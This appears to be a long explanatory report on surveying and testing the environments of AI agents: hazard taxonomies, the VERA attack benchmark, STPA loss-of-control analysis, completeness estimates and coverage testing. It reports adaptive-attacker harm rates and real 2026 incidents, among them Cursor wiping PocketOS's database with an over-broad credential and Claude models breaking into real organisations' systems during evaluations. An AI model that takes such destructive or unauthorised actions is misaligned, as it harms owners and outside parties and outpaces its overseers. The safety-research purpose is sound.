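Some rules refuse a command and let the agent try something else. The old log doesn't include what the agent would have tried, so the researchers reran those cases from saved copies of the sandbox. For one such rule, they could only narrow the harm rate to between 10.0% and 45.1% from a log of 7,200 runs. The reruns gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% they observed when the rule was in use.

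An experiment with two agents shows why it matters to test an agent in its saved surroundings. The second agent took over a workspace that the first had already changed, and it caused harm in 11.5% of runs. Tests that started from the workspace as the first agent had left it gave a rate of just under 12%, but tests in a clean workspace gave 17.8%, which overstated the danger. For the design firm's agent, a clean test server would probably understate the danger, because the server would have no old links or forgotten backups.

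Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the new rule and that nothing else changes, an assumption that fails if a colleague adds a link to the project folder. If last year's folders contained no backup, the log has no information about how the agent treats backups. The firm needs a survey to find out whether today's server still resembles the one in the log.

### From categories to test cases

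Tests can provide some of the missing evidence because engineers can create the situations they are worried about. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that builds taxonomies from the research literature and turns them into tests.

An AI agent worked through about 800 papers and sorted what it found into three trees, which cover risks (what harm results), attack methods (how someone causes it) and environments (where it happens). For each idea in a paper, the agent could create a category, add evidence to an existing one, merge duplicates, or delete a category that had lost its support. A new category needed support from at least five distinct papers or attack scenarios. The finished trees have 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments at their lowest levels.

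The five-source rule keeps out passing jargon and one-off claims, but it also keeps out a new hazard until several people have written about it. For example, the directory junction that led Claude Code to the wrong files might never get its own category, however much damage it did.

VERA then combines the trees. One risk, one method and one environment can go together in 124 × 77 × 30 = 286,440 ways, many of which make no sense. For each pair of a risk and a method, the system samples ten environments and keeps those with the resources that the scenario needs. After removing duplicates, Feng and colleagues had 39,078 candidates, and further filtering left 1,600 cases. Each case is a triple:

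σ = ⟨g, s₀, V⟩

The goal g is the harm to test for, such as exposing the credentials in a code repository. The starting state s₀ contains whatever the scenario needs, such as an email with a password in it. The verifier V is a short program that checks whether the harm occurred.

The agent under test works in a sandbox with email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search. Another AI model plays the attacker and has up to ten turns to adapt its approach. Each case has three versions: one in which the attacker writes the user's messages, one in which it also alters what the tools return, and a benign one with no attacker.

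Where possible, the verifier checks the final state of the environment, for example whether a payment went through. If that is inconclusive, it checks the record of tool calls. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves are the harm, as when the agent reveals a password. This order makes sense because an agent may claim to have refused a command it has already carried out.

| Version | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
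|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the messages: harm achieved | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Attacker also alters tool results: harm achieved | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| No attacker: task completed | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |

These agents ran on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which now have newer versions. The results show that a persistent attacker could usually get agents like these to do harm. Feng and colleagues also subtract the average for benign runs from the 90.6% and treat the 20-point gap as the amount an adaptive attacker adds. That comparison doesn't work, because one figure counts completed tasks and the other counts harm.

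These rates don't measure coverage, since a benchmark with a single case could have a success rate of 100%. Better evidence of breadth is that all eight broad groups of risk produced working cases in all ten broad groups of environment, which Feng and colleagues take as support for combining the trees. At the finer level, the cases are spread thinly, with an average of about 13 for each of the 124 risks. The 1,600 cases can include at most 43% of the 3,720 pairs of a risk and an environment, and at most 17% of the 9,548 pairs of a risk and a method.

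The benchmark's larger gap is that it leaves out accidents. Every harmful case requires an attack method, so the benchmark doesn't cover an agent that deletes a backup while trying to help. The benign runs check only whether the agent finished its task, so an agent that freed disk space by deleting the only copy of the accounts could still pass.

The design firm can still use this format for its own worksheet. For the backup, g would be "the server no longer has two intact copies of the accounts". The starting state s₀ would be a copy of the server with a nearly full disk and both files in place. V would open both files after the run and compare them with the originals. The firm could then vary whether the link, the backup and a running billing job are each present, which gives eight starting states to test.

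The chance of an accident in a year is the chance that the dangerous condition arises, multiplied by the chance that the agent then fails. A test like this measures only the second, so the firm has to estimate the first. If there is a 1% chance that a supplier uploads a hostile document and the agent obeys it half the time, the chance of an accident is 0.005, the figure in the firm's table. The firm can't use VERA's rates for how often the agent obeys, because VERA's attacker always writes the user's messages, while the supplier controls only a file.

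Engineers can put a rare combination of conditions in a test's starting state and run the agent a hundred times in an afternoon, instead of waiting a thousand years for the combination to occur. But they can do this only for conditions somebody has thought of, which is a strong argument for a taxonomy of environments.

### Starting from losses instead

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Nancy Leveson's work, begins at the other end. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to an AI company whose coding agents work on the company's own software. The method has four steps, shown here for the disk agent:

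1. Name the losses, then the states of the system that would lead to them under worst-case environmental conditions. The firm might name the loss of a client's files, and the state "the agent can permanently delete files outside its task".
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back. The manager instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the server, and the server reports the free space.
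3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why that might happen. The agent might have a false belief about the server, the feedback might arrive late, the command might not get through, or the server might respond in an unexpected way.

Carlucci and colleagues named six losses and eight hazards, and examined seven commands. They used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and another instance of the same model to group them into 35 types.

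Their results are good evidence for the method. One hazard is that an agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. AI companies that have published a figure report a delay of around 30 minutes before a person reviews a finished session, which is far too late to stop a mass deletion. This hazard comes from the relative timing of the agent and its reviewers, so a surveyor could list every link, backup and scheduled job on the server without finding it.

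STPA can also lead to safeguards that protect things nobody has listed, which a list of hazards can't do. The firm could start from the loss of files, derive the rule that the agent must never permanently delete anything, and enforce the rule by removing the agent's permission to do so. This would protect the backup that the surveyor missed, which accounted for the largest risk in the worked estimate.

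STPA also covers more of the surroundings than the phrase "worst-case environmental conditions" suggests, because it defines the system as roughly whatever its owners can control. The firm's server and staff would therefore be part of the system. But Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple and represented the company's entire codebase as a single box. An analyst would have to divide up such a box to look for hazards inside it, and a taxonomy is one way to do so.

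### Filling in the worst case

Deciding what counts as the worst case is the hard part. Suppose the firm follows the rule against permanent deletion, and the agent moves old files to a holding area on another disk. The firm's survey also found a program that removes files from staff laptops when they are deleted from the shared folder. That program may treat the moved files as deleted and remove the laptop copies, along with any changes that hadn't yet reached the server. Someone could lose a day's work even though the agent deleted nothing permanently. An analyst who didn't know about the program would have no reason to include this loss in the worst case.

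The analyst needs to know what is in the agent's environment to decide whether failures such as a broken holding disk, a blank tape, or an administrator restoring the wrong version are realistic. The analyst could do without this knowledge by assuming that everything outside the agent does the most harmful thing possible, but no useful agent is safe under that assumption.

Robotics offers a more successful example. Katranis and colleagues assume that a person may walk towards the robot at any moment, and score the robot's direction of travel as:

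r = (1 + cos θ) / 2

θ is the angle between the robot's movement and the direction in which the danger rises fastest. A robot heading straight for the person scores 1, and one moving directly away scores 0. The worst case can be calculated here only because we know that the workspace contains a person, that people walk, and that a collision is the danger. If the main danger were a wet floor behind the robot, the same formula would give a low score to movement toward it.

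The 2026 study also includes features of the environment, although it didn't start from a list of them. The analyst introduces them in the fourth step, which requires explaining how a command could go wrong. The last column below applies some of the study's scenario types to the design firm.

| Type of scenario | Feature it depends on | On the design firm's server |
|---|---|---|
| A permission change has no effect | A stored credential from before the change | The agent keeps its old access after an administrator narrows the account |
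| A stop command comes too late | Automated programs that have already picked up the output | The laptops have already repeated the deletion |
| Work continues after a stop | Processes that the agent started | A deletion script runs on after someone shuts down the agent |
| A stop causes damage | An operation with several steps | A half-moved file is incomplete on both disks |

Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. They also expect different analysts to derive different control structures and hazards from the same documents. The analysis therefore relied on an implicit list of features, drawn from the model's training and the analysts' experience. A written list would at least let a reviewer see what was missing.

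So a firm can sometimes do without a list, but only where it can remove a dangerous ability completely. Even then, someone has to check that the removal worked, and the stored credential in the table shows how it might fail. For abilities the agent needs to keep, the firm still has to work out the worst case, and it can do that better by surveying the actual server than by relying on memory.

The two approaches also differ on whether to put numbers on risks. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings, because the public record has no data on how often such events occur and estimates would look better founded than they are. Wisakanto and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that a documented estimate within a factor of ten is still more useful than calling a risk "plausible". The design firm can estimate some hazards better than others. It can count how often its billing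 job fails, but any figure for a hostile supplier is close to a guess. Even then, the firm can ask how likely the event would have to be to justify a safeguard, as with the $2,000 protection for the backup.

The firm could combine the approaches. It could use STPA to list the agent's commands and the ways each could be dangerous, then go through the survey row by row and ask which feature would make each command's result worst. With four commands and the 12 entries in the disk survey, there would be 48 questions, or about four hours' work at five minutes each.

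## How complete a taxonomy is and how to measure it

The 48 questions cover only the 12 entries in the disk survey, so they can't reveal a hazard the survey missed. The firm would like to know how many entries are missing. Nobody can count them directly, and each of the several indirect measures relies on an assumption that may be false.

Category completeness is not a useful measure, because adding an "other" category is enough to achieve it. A catch-all category can also go by another name. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, asked 26 workers to classify the risks of AI agents at work using three taxonomies, including one from the AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks. The workers could classify at least 96% of the risks with that taxonomy, but 52% of their answers went to a single category, "AI system safety, failures,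 and limitations", which indicates little more than that an AI system went wrong. Anyone who reports how many cases fit a taxonomy should also report how many fell into its largest category.

### Gaps that complete categories leave open

Many hazards are combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list. If each feature is either present or absent, the counts are:

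| Features | Pairs of features | Combinations of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 12 | 66 | 4,096 |
| 30 | 435 | About 1.07 billion |

The firm's staff could discuss all 66 pairs from the disk survey in a day or two. Testing all 4,096 combinations at ten minutes each would take four weeks of continuous running, and with 30 features it would take about 20,000 years.

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) suggests a compromise from software testing, covering every pair of features, or every group of three, but not every full combination. This takes far fewer tests. For the link, the backup and the billing job in the disk survey, four tests cover every pair: one with none of them present, and one for each way of having exactly two. For 12 features, seven well-chosen tests are enough. But the four tests never include all three features at once, so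 they would miss an accident that happens only when the billing job is reading the backup at the moment the agent reaches it through the link.

Counting combinations also assumes that someone has named all the relevant features. Alexander and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a crash and slides on snow-covered grass towards a group of children. If the robot's software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, engineers can test it in all three and report full coverage without testing it in snow.

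Even a complete list goes out of date. If each of the design firm's 40 staff creates one new link a year, a survey that was complete on January 1 will be missing about three links by the end of the month.

### Checking one list against another

The easiest way to measure completeness is to count how many items on someone else's list a taxonomy covers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, does this for a taxonomy of 185 narrow types of risk that the team uses to train guard models. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 items in OWASP's top ten for applications built on language models, 8 of the 17 in OWASP's list of threats to agents, and 6 of the 10 in OWASP's top ten for agentic applications.

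The same taxonomy is 80%, 47% or 60% complete, depending on which list it is compared with. These percentages also give every item equal weight, although some items matter far more than others. A detailed taxonomy isn't necessarily a broad one, since one with 185 types of risk still leaves out more than half the items on a list of 17.

The team explains that every uncovered item lies outside its scope because its guard models check one message at a time. That scope is reasonable for a product, but using it to measure completeness is circular, since any taxonomy covers everything in its scope if the scope excludes whatever it doesn't cover. The uncovered items include the software supply chain, sandboxing, audit logs and communication between agents, all of which are part of an agent's surroundings.

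The team also built its taxonomy from a survey of the same OWASP documents, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the taxonomy is complete. Any hazard that OWASP's experts overlooked is probably missing from both.

La Malfa and colleagues checked whether each of the 15 categories in their taxonomy appeared in ten established frameworks. "Operational failures" had no full match in any of them and was absent from eight, which is a good reason to add it. But this procedure can only find gaps in the older frameworks. To find gaps in the new taxonomy, someone would have to look for each of the ten frameworks' categories among the 15.

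### Counting the cases that don't fit

Sorting cases into a taxonomy can test it more directly than comparing it with other lists. La Malfa and colleagues had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, such as diagnosing patients in acute care. They added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failure cases from *Agents of Chaos*. They tried to sort all 8,589 cases into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, and created new categories and subcategories from those that didn't fit.

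The number of cases that didn't fit the older taxonomy would be a useful measure of how incomplete it was, but that number isn't in the paper's main text. The finished taxonomy has room for every case because La Malfa and colleagues kept adding to it until everything fitted, so the fit isn't evidence that the taxonomy is complete.

One of the taxonomy's 15 categories, "Geopolitical and security risks", contains none of the 8,356 generated scenarios and came entirely from real incidents. A few hundred real incidents therefore revealed a category that thousands of generated scenarios had missed, which shows that a large set of cases from one source can still be incomplete. The researchers had asked the model about one job task at a time, which may have steered it away from risks larger than a workplace.

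A fairer test uses cases that played no part in building the taxonomy. The 26 workers tried to classify 130 such cases and succeeded with 97.7% under the new taxonomy, and with 96.2% and 96.9% under the two older ones. The difference is one or two cases, so this test can't show which of the three is most complete.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, checked whether their searches had missed relevant incidents. They wanted incidents in which an agent had failed the people who used or encountered it. They searched two public databases, which held 3,754 records in total, for product names, tags and words in titles, and retrieved 979 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, they had 695 incidents, which they sorted into 12 failure modes. They then read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the searches had not retrieved, and found 23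 incidents that belonged in the study.

If the sample was typical, the searches missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total. Yet all 23 fitted the existing failure modes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy was saturated, meaning that further cases would add no new categories. The taxonomy therefore seems complete in its categories even though about a quarter of the incidents were missing.

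"Saturated" is a little strong for a sample of 23. Even if one in eight of the missed incidents had needed a new failure mode, a sample of 23 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of those incidents. The sample also came from the same two databases, so it couldn't include incidents that neither had recorded.

The design firm could copy this method, because its server can produce a complete list of files to sample from. But random sampling often misses rare hazards. If an administrator checked 300 random files and found no hazard that the survey had missed, up to 1% of the files could still contain one, which is 10,000 files on a server with a million. Listing every link and scheduled job on the server would be better, since there are probably few enough to check them all.

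### Estimating what two searches both missed

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and fishing again. If few of the fish in the second catch have tags, the lake must hold many more than they have caught. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

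Wang and colleagues report figures that suit it. They looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with six in both. That makes 30 different incidents. They used the small overlap to argue that neither database was enough by itself, but it can also give an estimate of the total. The first database had caught 6 of the 16 incidents in the second, or 37.5%. If it had caught the same share of all such incidents, its 20 would be 37.5% of the total:

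N = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

On this estimate, both databases missed about 23 incidents. Statisticians often prefer a version by Chapman for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

N = (21 × 17) / 7 − 1 = 50

Both estimates are very rough because they rest on only six shared incidents. A standard 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from the 30 incidents already seen to about 72.

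The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent, so that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This is almost certainly false. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many about large companies in English-speaking countries. Suppose there were 100 incidents and only 50 reached the press. Each database picks up 40% of those 50, or 20 each, with eight in common. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 8 = 50, which counts only the incidents that reached the press and misses the other 50.

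Mistakes in matching usually push the estimate the other way, making it too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures, so the population looks too large. The same can happen with incidents, since one database might call something an "agent" in its title where the other calls it a "chatbot". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD's incident monitor, which groups news articles over a four-day window, can split one event across several entries. If Wang and colleagues had missed two matches among their 20 and 16 incidents, the true overlap would be eight and the estimate would fall from 53 to 40.

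So 53 has at least two errors of unknown size, probably in opposite directions. It is still a reason to think 30 is unlikely to be the total, but it is too unreliable to use for planning.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the right answer was known. The aim was to count actions that an agent had taken but that no log contained. Theodoro ran agents' recorded sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the programs that passed on two of its logs. A third record showed only the final state of the system. In 269 of 277 runs, the method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their records. Counting those as failures would bring the success rate down to just under 90%.)

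Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the same 277 runs. The two remaining logs tended to lose the same actions because Theodoro had shut down both relay programs together. The two incident databases also had gaps in common.

In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no mark on the final state. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals became hardly any wider, so an auditor would have seen no sign of a problem in the result. Theodoro proposes six conditions that someone has to check in the design of the logs, because no one can tell from the estimate whether they hold.

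Sometimes it is better not to estimate how much is missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from many countries. The original plan was to estimate the number of missing accidents by capture-recapture, comparing the collection with two worldwide lists. The final version leaves out this estimate because the collection already included both lists, so the overlap would have measured how well the software copied them. The same objection applies to taxonomies of AI risk that borrow from one another.

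The design firm could send two surveyors to examine the server separately. If one found 12 hazards, the other found 10, and eight were the same, the estimated total would be 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. Software engineers have long used inspectors this way, although *"Not Used Elsewhere"* mentions that nobody knew the true number of defects in an early application to 13 reviews. The firm should choose surveyors with different backgrounds, such as an administrator and a bookkeeper, because two administrators might both mistake "ledger-copy.db" for a spare duplicate.

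### The chance that the next hazard is new

A firm may care less about how many types of hazard exist than about whether the next accident will be of a type it has never seen. Suppose it has 100 accident reports, and 12 types of accident appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing, is the number of types seen once divided by the number of reports:

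12 / 100 = 12%

This works because a report picked at random from the 100 has a 12% chance of having a type that appears in none of the other 99. If the next report is like the ones already collected, it should have about the same chance of having a new type.

The estimate is simple but surprisingly accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error at about 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the number of reports. With 100 reports, the typical error is at most about eight percentage points. That is large relative to 12%, but the error shrinks as reports accumulate.

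*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states that the guarantee depends on independent reports from a single, unchanging source. Agents' environments rarely stay the same. If the design firm gives its agent an email account in June, the reports up to May contain no accidents with email, and the 12% estimate doesn't account for them. Attackers also break the assumption, because someone who knows which attacks the firm has already seen will deliberately choose a different one. The chance that the next attack is new could then be close to 100%.

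The estimate also depends on how the categories are drawn. It is zero if the firm files every accident under "agent error", because no type then appears exactly once, and 100% if every accident gets its own category. A catch-all category therefore makes a taxonomy look better on this measure, just as it did when the workers classified risks. Duplicate reports also lower the estimate, which falls to zero if every accident is recorded twice.

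*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from new situations to those that a system has met too few times to handle reliably. For example, the design firm might decide that its agent needs at least five tests with each kind of backup, then estimate how often the agent will meet a kind that has had fewer. This estimate is more useful than the chance of meeting a completely new kind, but it needs the same assumptions.

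### Counting the situations a test has covered

Roboticists have their own measure, situation coverage, which is the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes. Harper and Caleb-Solly planned to use it alongside ESHA. For example, 15 shapes of road junction and four kinds of road user combine to make 60 situations for a car. If engineers have tested 45 of them, coverage is 75%.

Alexander and colleagues, who proposed the measure, note that it assumes all situations in one cell of the grid are alike, so that a car that passes one test would pass every other test in that cell. They also warn that engineers could reach a high score by piecing together easy tests, and that nobody should rely on coverage alone.

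If coverage is a good measure, tests that cover more situations should find more faults. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tested this on a simple simulated car with seven deliberate faults. They divided the possible road maps into 216 cells by splitting each of three distances into six levels. One method ran a map only if it filled an empty cell, and the other ran maps at random for the same amount of computing time. The systematic method covered about 80% of the cells and the random one about 36%, but both found all seven faults. In further runs, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found a fault.

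Hawkins and Alexander suspected that the faults had been too easy. They had chosen those seven from a set of 20 because they were easy to trigger, and the car often crashed even without them. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) therefore used subtler faults and a more realistic simulation of a car at a junction. They expected systematic coverage to reveal more of the faults this time, but random testing did. The experiment was small, and systematic testing recorded fewer crashes with one of the faults than with no fault, so chance clearly played a part.

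The clearest evidence comes from *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, in which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a surgical robot withdrawing a needle from an eye through a small opening. They divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells by angle and depth, and observed seven failure patterns, such as leaving through the opening and then touching forbidden tissue from outside.

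| How they chose the tests | Tests | Cells covered | Failure patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each cell | 5,075 | 100% | 3 of 7 |
| At random | 18,412 in four runs | 52% per run | 6 of 7 |
| Genetic search, which concentrates on areas that produce failures | 18,412 in four runs | 12% per run | 7 of 7 |

The last two methods had an advantage in this comparison because they had more than three times as many tests. The genetic search also started from information about where earlier trials had failed. But the first row alone shows that full coverage can miss most kinds of failure, because two starting positions in the same cell can lead to different results.

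The researchers also compared two ways of describing the starting positions. They found 624 failures in six patterns when they drew random positions by angle and depth, and 943 failures, all in one pattern, when they drew them by the position of the needle's tip in space. Coverage was almost identical. A good description of the environment can therefore improve a search even when the coverage score barely changes.

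Random tests in a simulator nearly meet the conditions for the Good-Turing estimate, since the tester draws each one independently from a fixed source. Among the 624 failures, one pattern appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next failure would show a new pattern was about 1 in 624, or 0.16%. The genetic search did find a new pattern, the seventh. The estimate applies only to failures in this simulator, not to those in an operating theatre.

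The most encouraging results come from tests of a mine-inspection drone. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) described the drone's environment with five two-valued features, such as normal light or total darkness, which gives 32 situations. Their full description of a mine also includes dust, methane, machinery and roof types, giving thousands of combinations. They call the space of possible situations limitless, so a score of 100% on the 32 situations would show very little about mines in general. Their tests still detected all three planted faults, one of which delayed the drone's recognition of a person by three seconds.

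A follow-up study, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), stopped treating all situations equally. It used rules based on expert knowledge to give each situation a risk score, with high scores for situations such as narrow, dark tunnels, and flew the drone only in those that scored above 0.7. With ten runs for each of five faults, the high-risk situations exposed a fault in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 12 of 50 for situations chosen at random.

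Some of that large difference may not be due to the faults. The paper describes no flights by an unmodified drone in the same risky situations, and in the 2025 study a drone with no planted fault flew into a bar in total darkness. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this problem by running identical situations with and without each fault and counting only the extra crashes.

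If the result holds up, knowing which features are dangerous is more useful than covering all of them evenly. That would support the use of hazard surveys, which are meant to supply this knowledge. But a feature that no expert has thought of adds nothing to the risk score, so tests chosen by that score may never include it.

### Whether a long list makes people overconfident

A worksheet with 200 rows and a coverage score looks complete, and people who trust it may stop looking for missing hazards. Some psychological evidence supports this worry. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) examined how people read diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, and found that they were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out.

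Suppose a diagram of why an agent deletes the wrong file assigns a probability of 40% to misread instructions, 30% to hidden links, 20% to unlabelled backups and 10% to "all other causes". If someone removes the branch for hidden links, its 30% should move to "all other causes", raising that category to 40%. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, also report that people don't move the full probability of a removed branch, so they underestimate the "other" category.

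The best argument for using an incomplete taxonomy is that people who search without a list also miss hazards, and have no "other" row to remind them to look further. In Guiochet's study of a robotic walking frame, an expert workshop found six hazards and a systematic method found 16. Hawkins and Alexander note that a tester who invents tests directly may share the designer's mistaken assumptions. A tester who first lists the kinds of junction, weather and road user, and then generates tests from that list, is less likely to repeat exactly the same mistakes.

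This reply needs better evidence than Guiochet's single comparison. The car experiments compared systematic with unsystematic search under controlled conditions, and systematic search did no better. But they tested how a computer picks cases from a space that people had already defined, so they don't show whether a checklist helps a person define that space.

A direct test would be fairly cheap to run on software. Researchers could plant 20 hazards in copies of a server, randomly assign analysts to work with or without a taxonomy, and give everyone three hours. Each analyst would then guess how many hazards were left. Suppose the group with the taxonomy found 15 on average and guessed that one remained, while the other group found 10 and guessed that eight remained. Both sides of the argument would be right, because the taxonomy would have helped analysts find more hazards but led them to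 underestimate how many they had missed. The planted hazards would have to be hard to find, to avoid the problem with the seven easy faults.

Until someone does this, the fault-tree studies give good reason to distrust the "other" row but only weak reason to work without a list. The firm can reduce the danger by estimating that row with one of the measures above instead of by feel. But it shouldn't assume that the missing hazards are as mild as the listed ones. In the firm's own risk estimate, the forgotten backup was one of four hazards and accounted for 60% of the expected loss.

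## Checking taxonomies against incidents and revising them

An accident can reveal a hazard that a survey missed, but it also makes the hazard look more obvious than it was. Once a company knows which credential allowed its database to be destroyed, it seems obvious that the credential belonged on the worksheet. A fair test is whether a careful analyst using lists that existed before the accident would have recorded the feature that mattered. Two incidents from 2026 can be checked this way because companies involved published detailed accounts.

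### A credential that opened too much

In April 2026, Cursor wiped a database belonging to PocketOS, whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes.

The cloud provider Railway hosted the database and explained the causes in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway credential on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage that held the live data. The credential gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered credentials with narrower access, but its set-up process didn't make that choice obvious. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which reproduces the founder's post, adds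 that PocketOS had created the credential to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete live data.

Two other features made the mistake worse. Railway gave people who deleted storage through its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the storage immediately. The request also hid the backups, so they seemed to be gone. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway now delays both kinds of deletion by 48 hours.

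### A simulation with a live internet connection

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but the test machines did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests. Neither company knew about the connection. The prompts also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

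Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target of the same name and took data from the company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it worked out that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

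### What an analyst could have recorded

| Feature | Earlier prompt to look for it | How much the judgement relies on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| The credential opened PocketOS's whole account | OWASP's "identity and privilege abuse" | Little |
| Direct requests deleted data at once | ISO/IEC's question of whether anyone can limit the damage | Quite a lot |
| Deleting the storage also hid its backups | The same question | Little, since administrators have long kept backups apart |
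| The test machines could reach the internet | "Access control" in the taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues | Little, since the prompts already mentioned internet access |
| The fictional company shared a real company's name | None of the lists discussed so far | A great deal |

The PocketOS credential would have been harder to spot beforehand than the table suggests. *TClone* (2026) measured what an ordinary computer exposes to an agent and found more than 100,000 files, far more than typical tasks use. The credential was in one file on such a machine. An analyst could have used a category as a prompt to look for credentials, but searching every file would realistically have required a program.

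The immediate deletion shows how a correct prompt can still lead to a wrong entry. An analyst who knew Railway's website would have written that deletions could be undone within 48 hours, which was true for a person using the website but not for the agent. The analyst would have needed to specify which route the entry applied to, but few people would have thought of that before April.

In the Anthropic tests, by contrast, the description of the environment was wrong. An analyst who relied on the test documents would have copied "no internet access" into the worksheet. An authorisation profile of the kind the World Economic Forum proposes could have contained the same statement and still been fully signed. In Harper and Caleb-Solly's terms, the edge of the simulation was a fiat boundary, since it existed in the prompt but not in the network.

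To fix this, the worksheet needs a column for how someone checked each entry, whether by reading a document, asking a colleague, or testing the system. An extra category would not help. For example, a short program could have tried to reach an outside address before each run. Anthropic lists checking every internet route among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Improving a taxonomy also doesn't help people who never use it. Antipov describes the July database accident, which came three months after PocketOS, as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can do. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. OWASP's list already included this category of hazard before any of these accidents.

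### The Agent Incident Registry

A few well-known cases can't show which kinds of accident a taxonomy ought to cover. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present a catalogue of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record must have a source, a word-for-word quotation that supports it, and a permanent identifier. It also has labels for:

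- *Causal role*: whether the agent acted, was the target, produced something that a person acted on, or only gave a response.
- *Disclosure class*: whether the event was an attack in the wild, a failure with no attacker, a weakness reported to the maker, or a research demonstration.
- *Mechanism*: what type of product was involved, what set off the event, how independently the agent was working, and which safeguards were present.
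- *Outcome*: whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

Labels are recorded as "unknown" when the source doesn't give enough information to choose one. A second person checked all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people would choose the same labels independently. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

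| How the event became public | Records | Records with a real consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm. This share depends on how many demonstrations researchers publish, so it doesn't show that 24% of agent failures are harmful. It rises to 31% without the records from one security researcher's website, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

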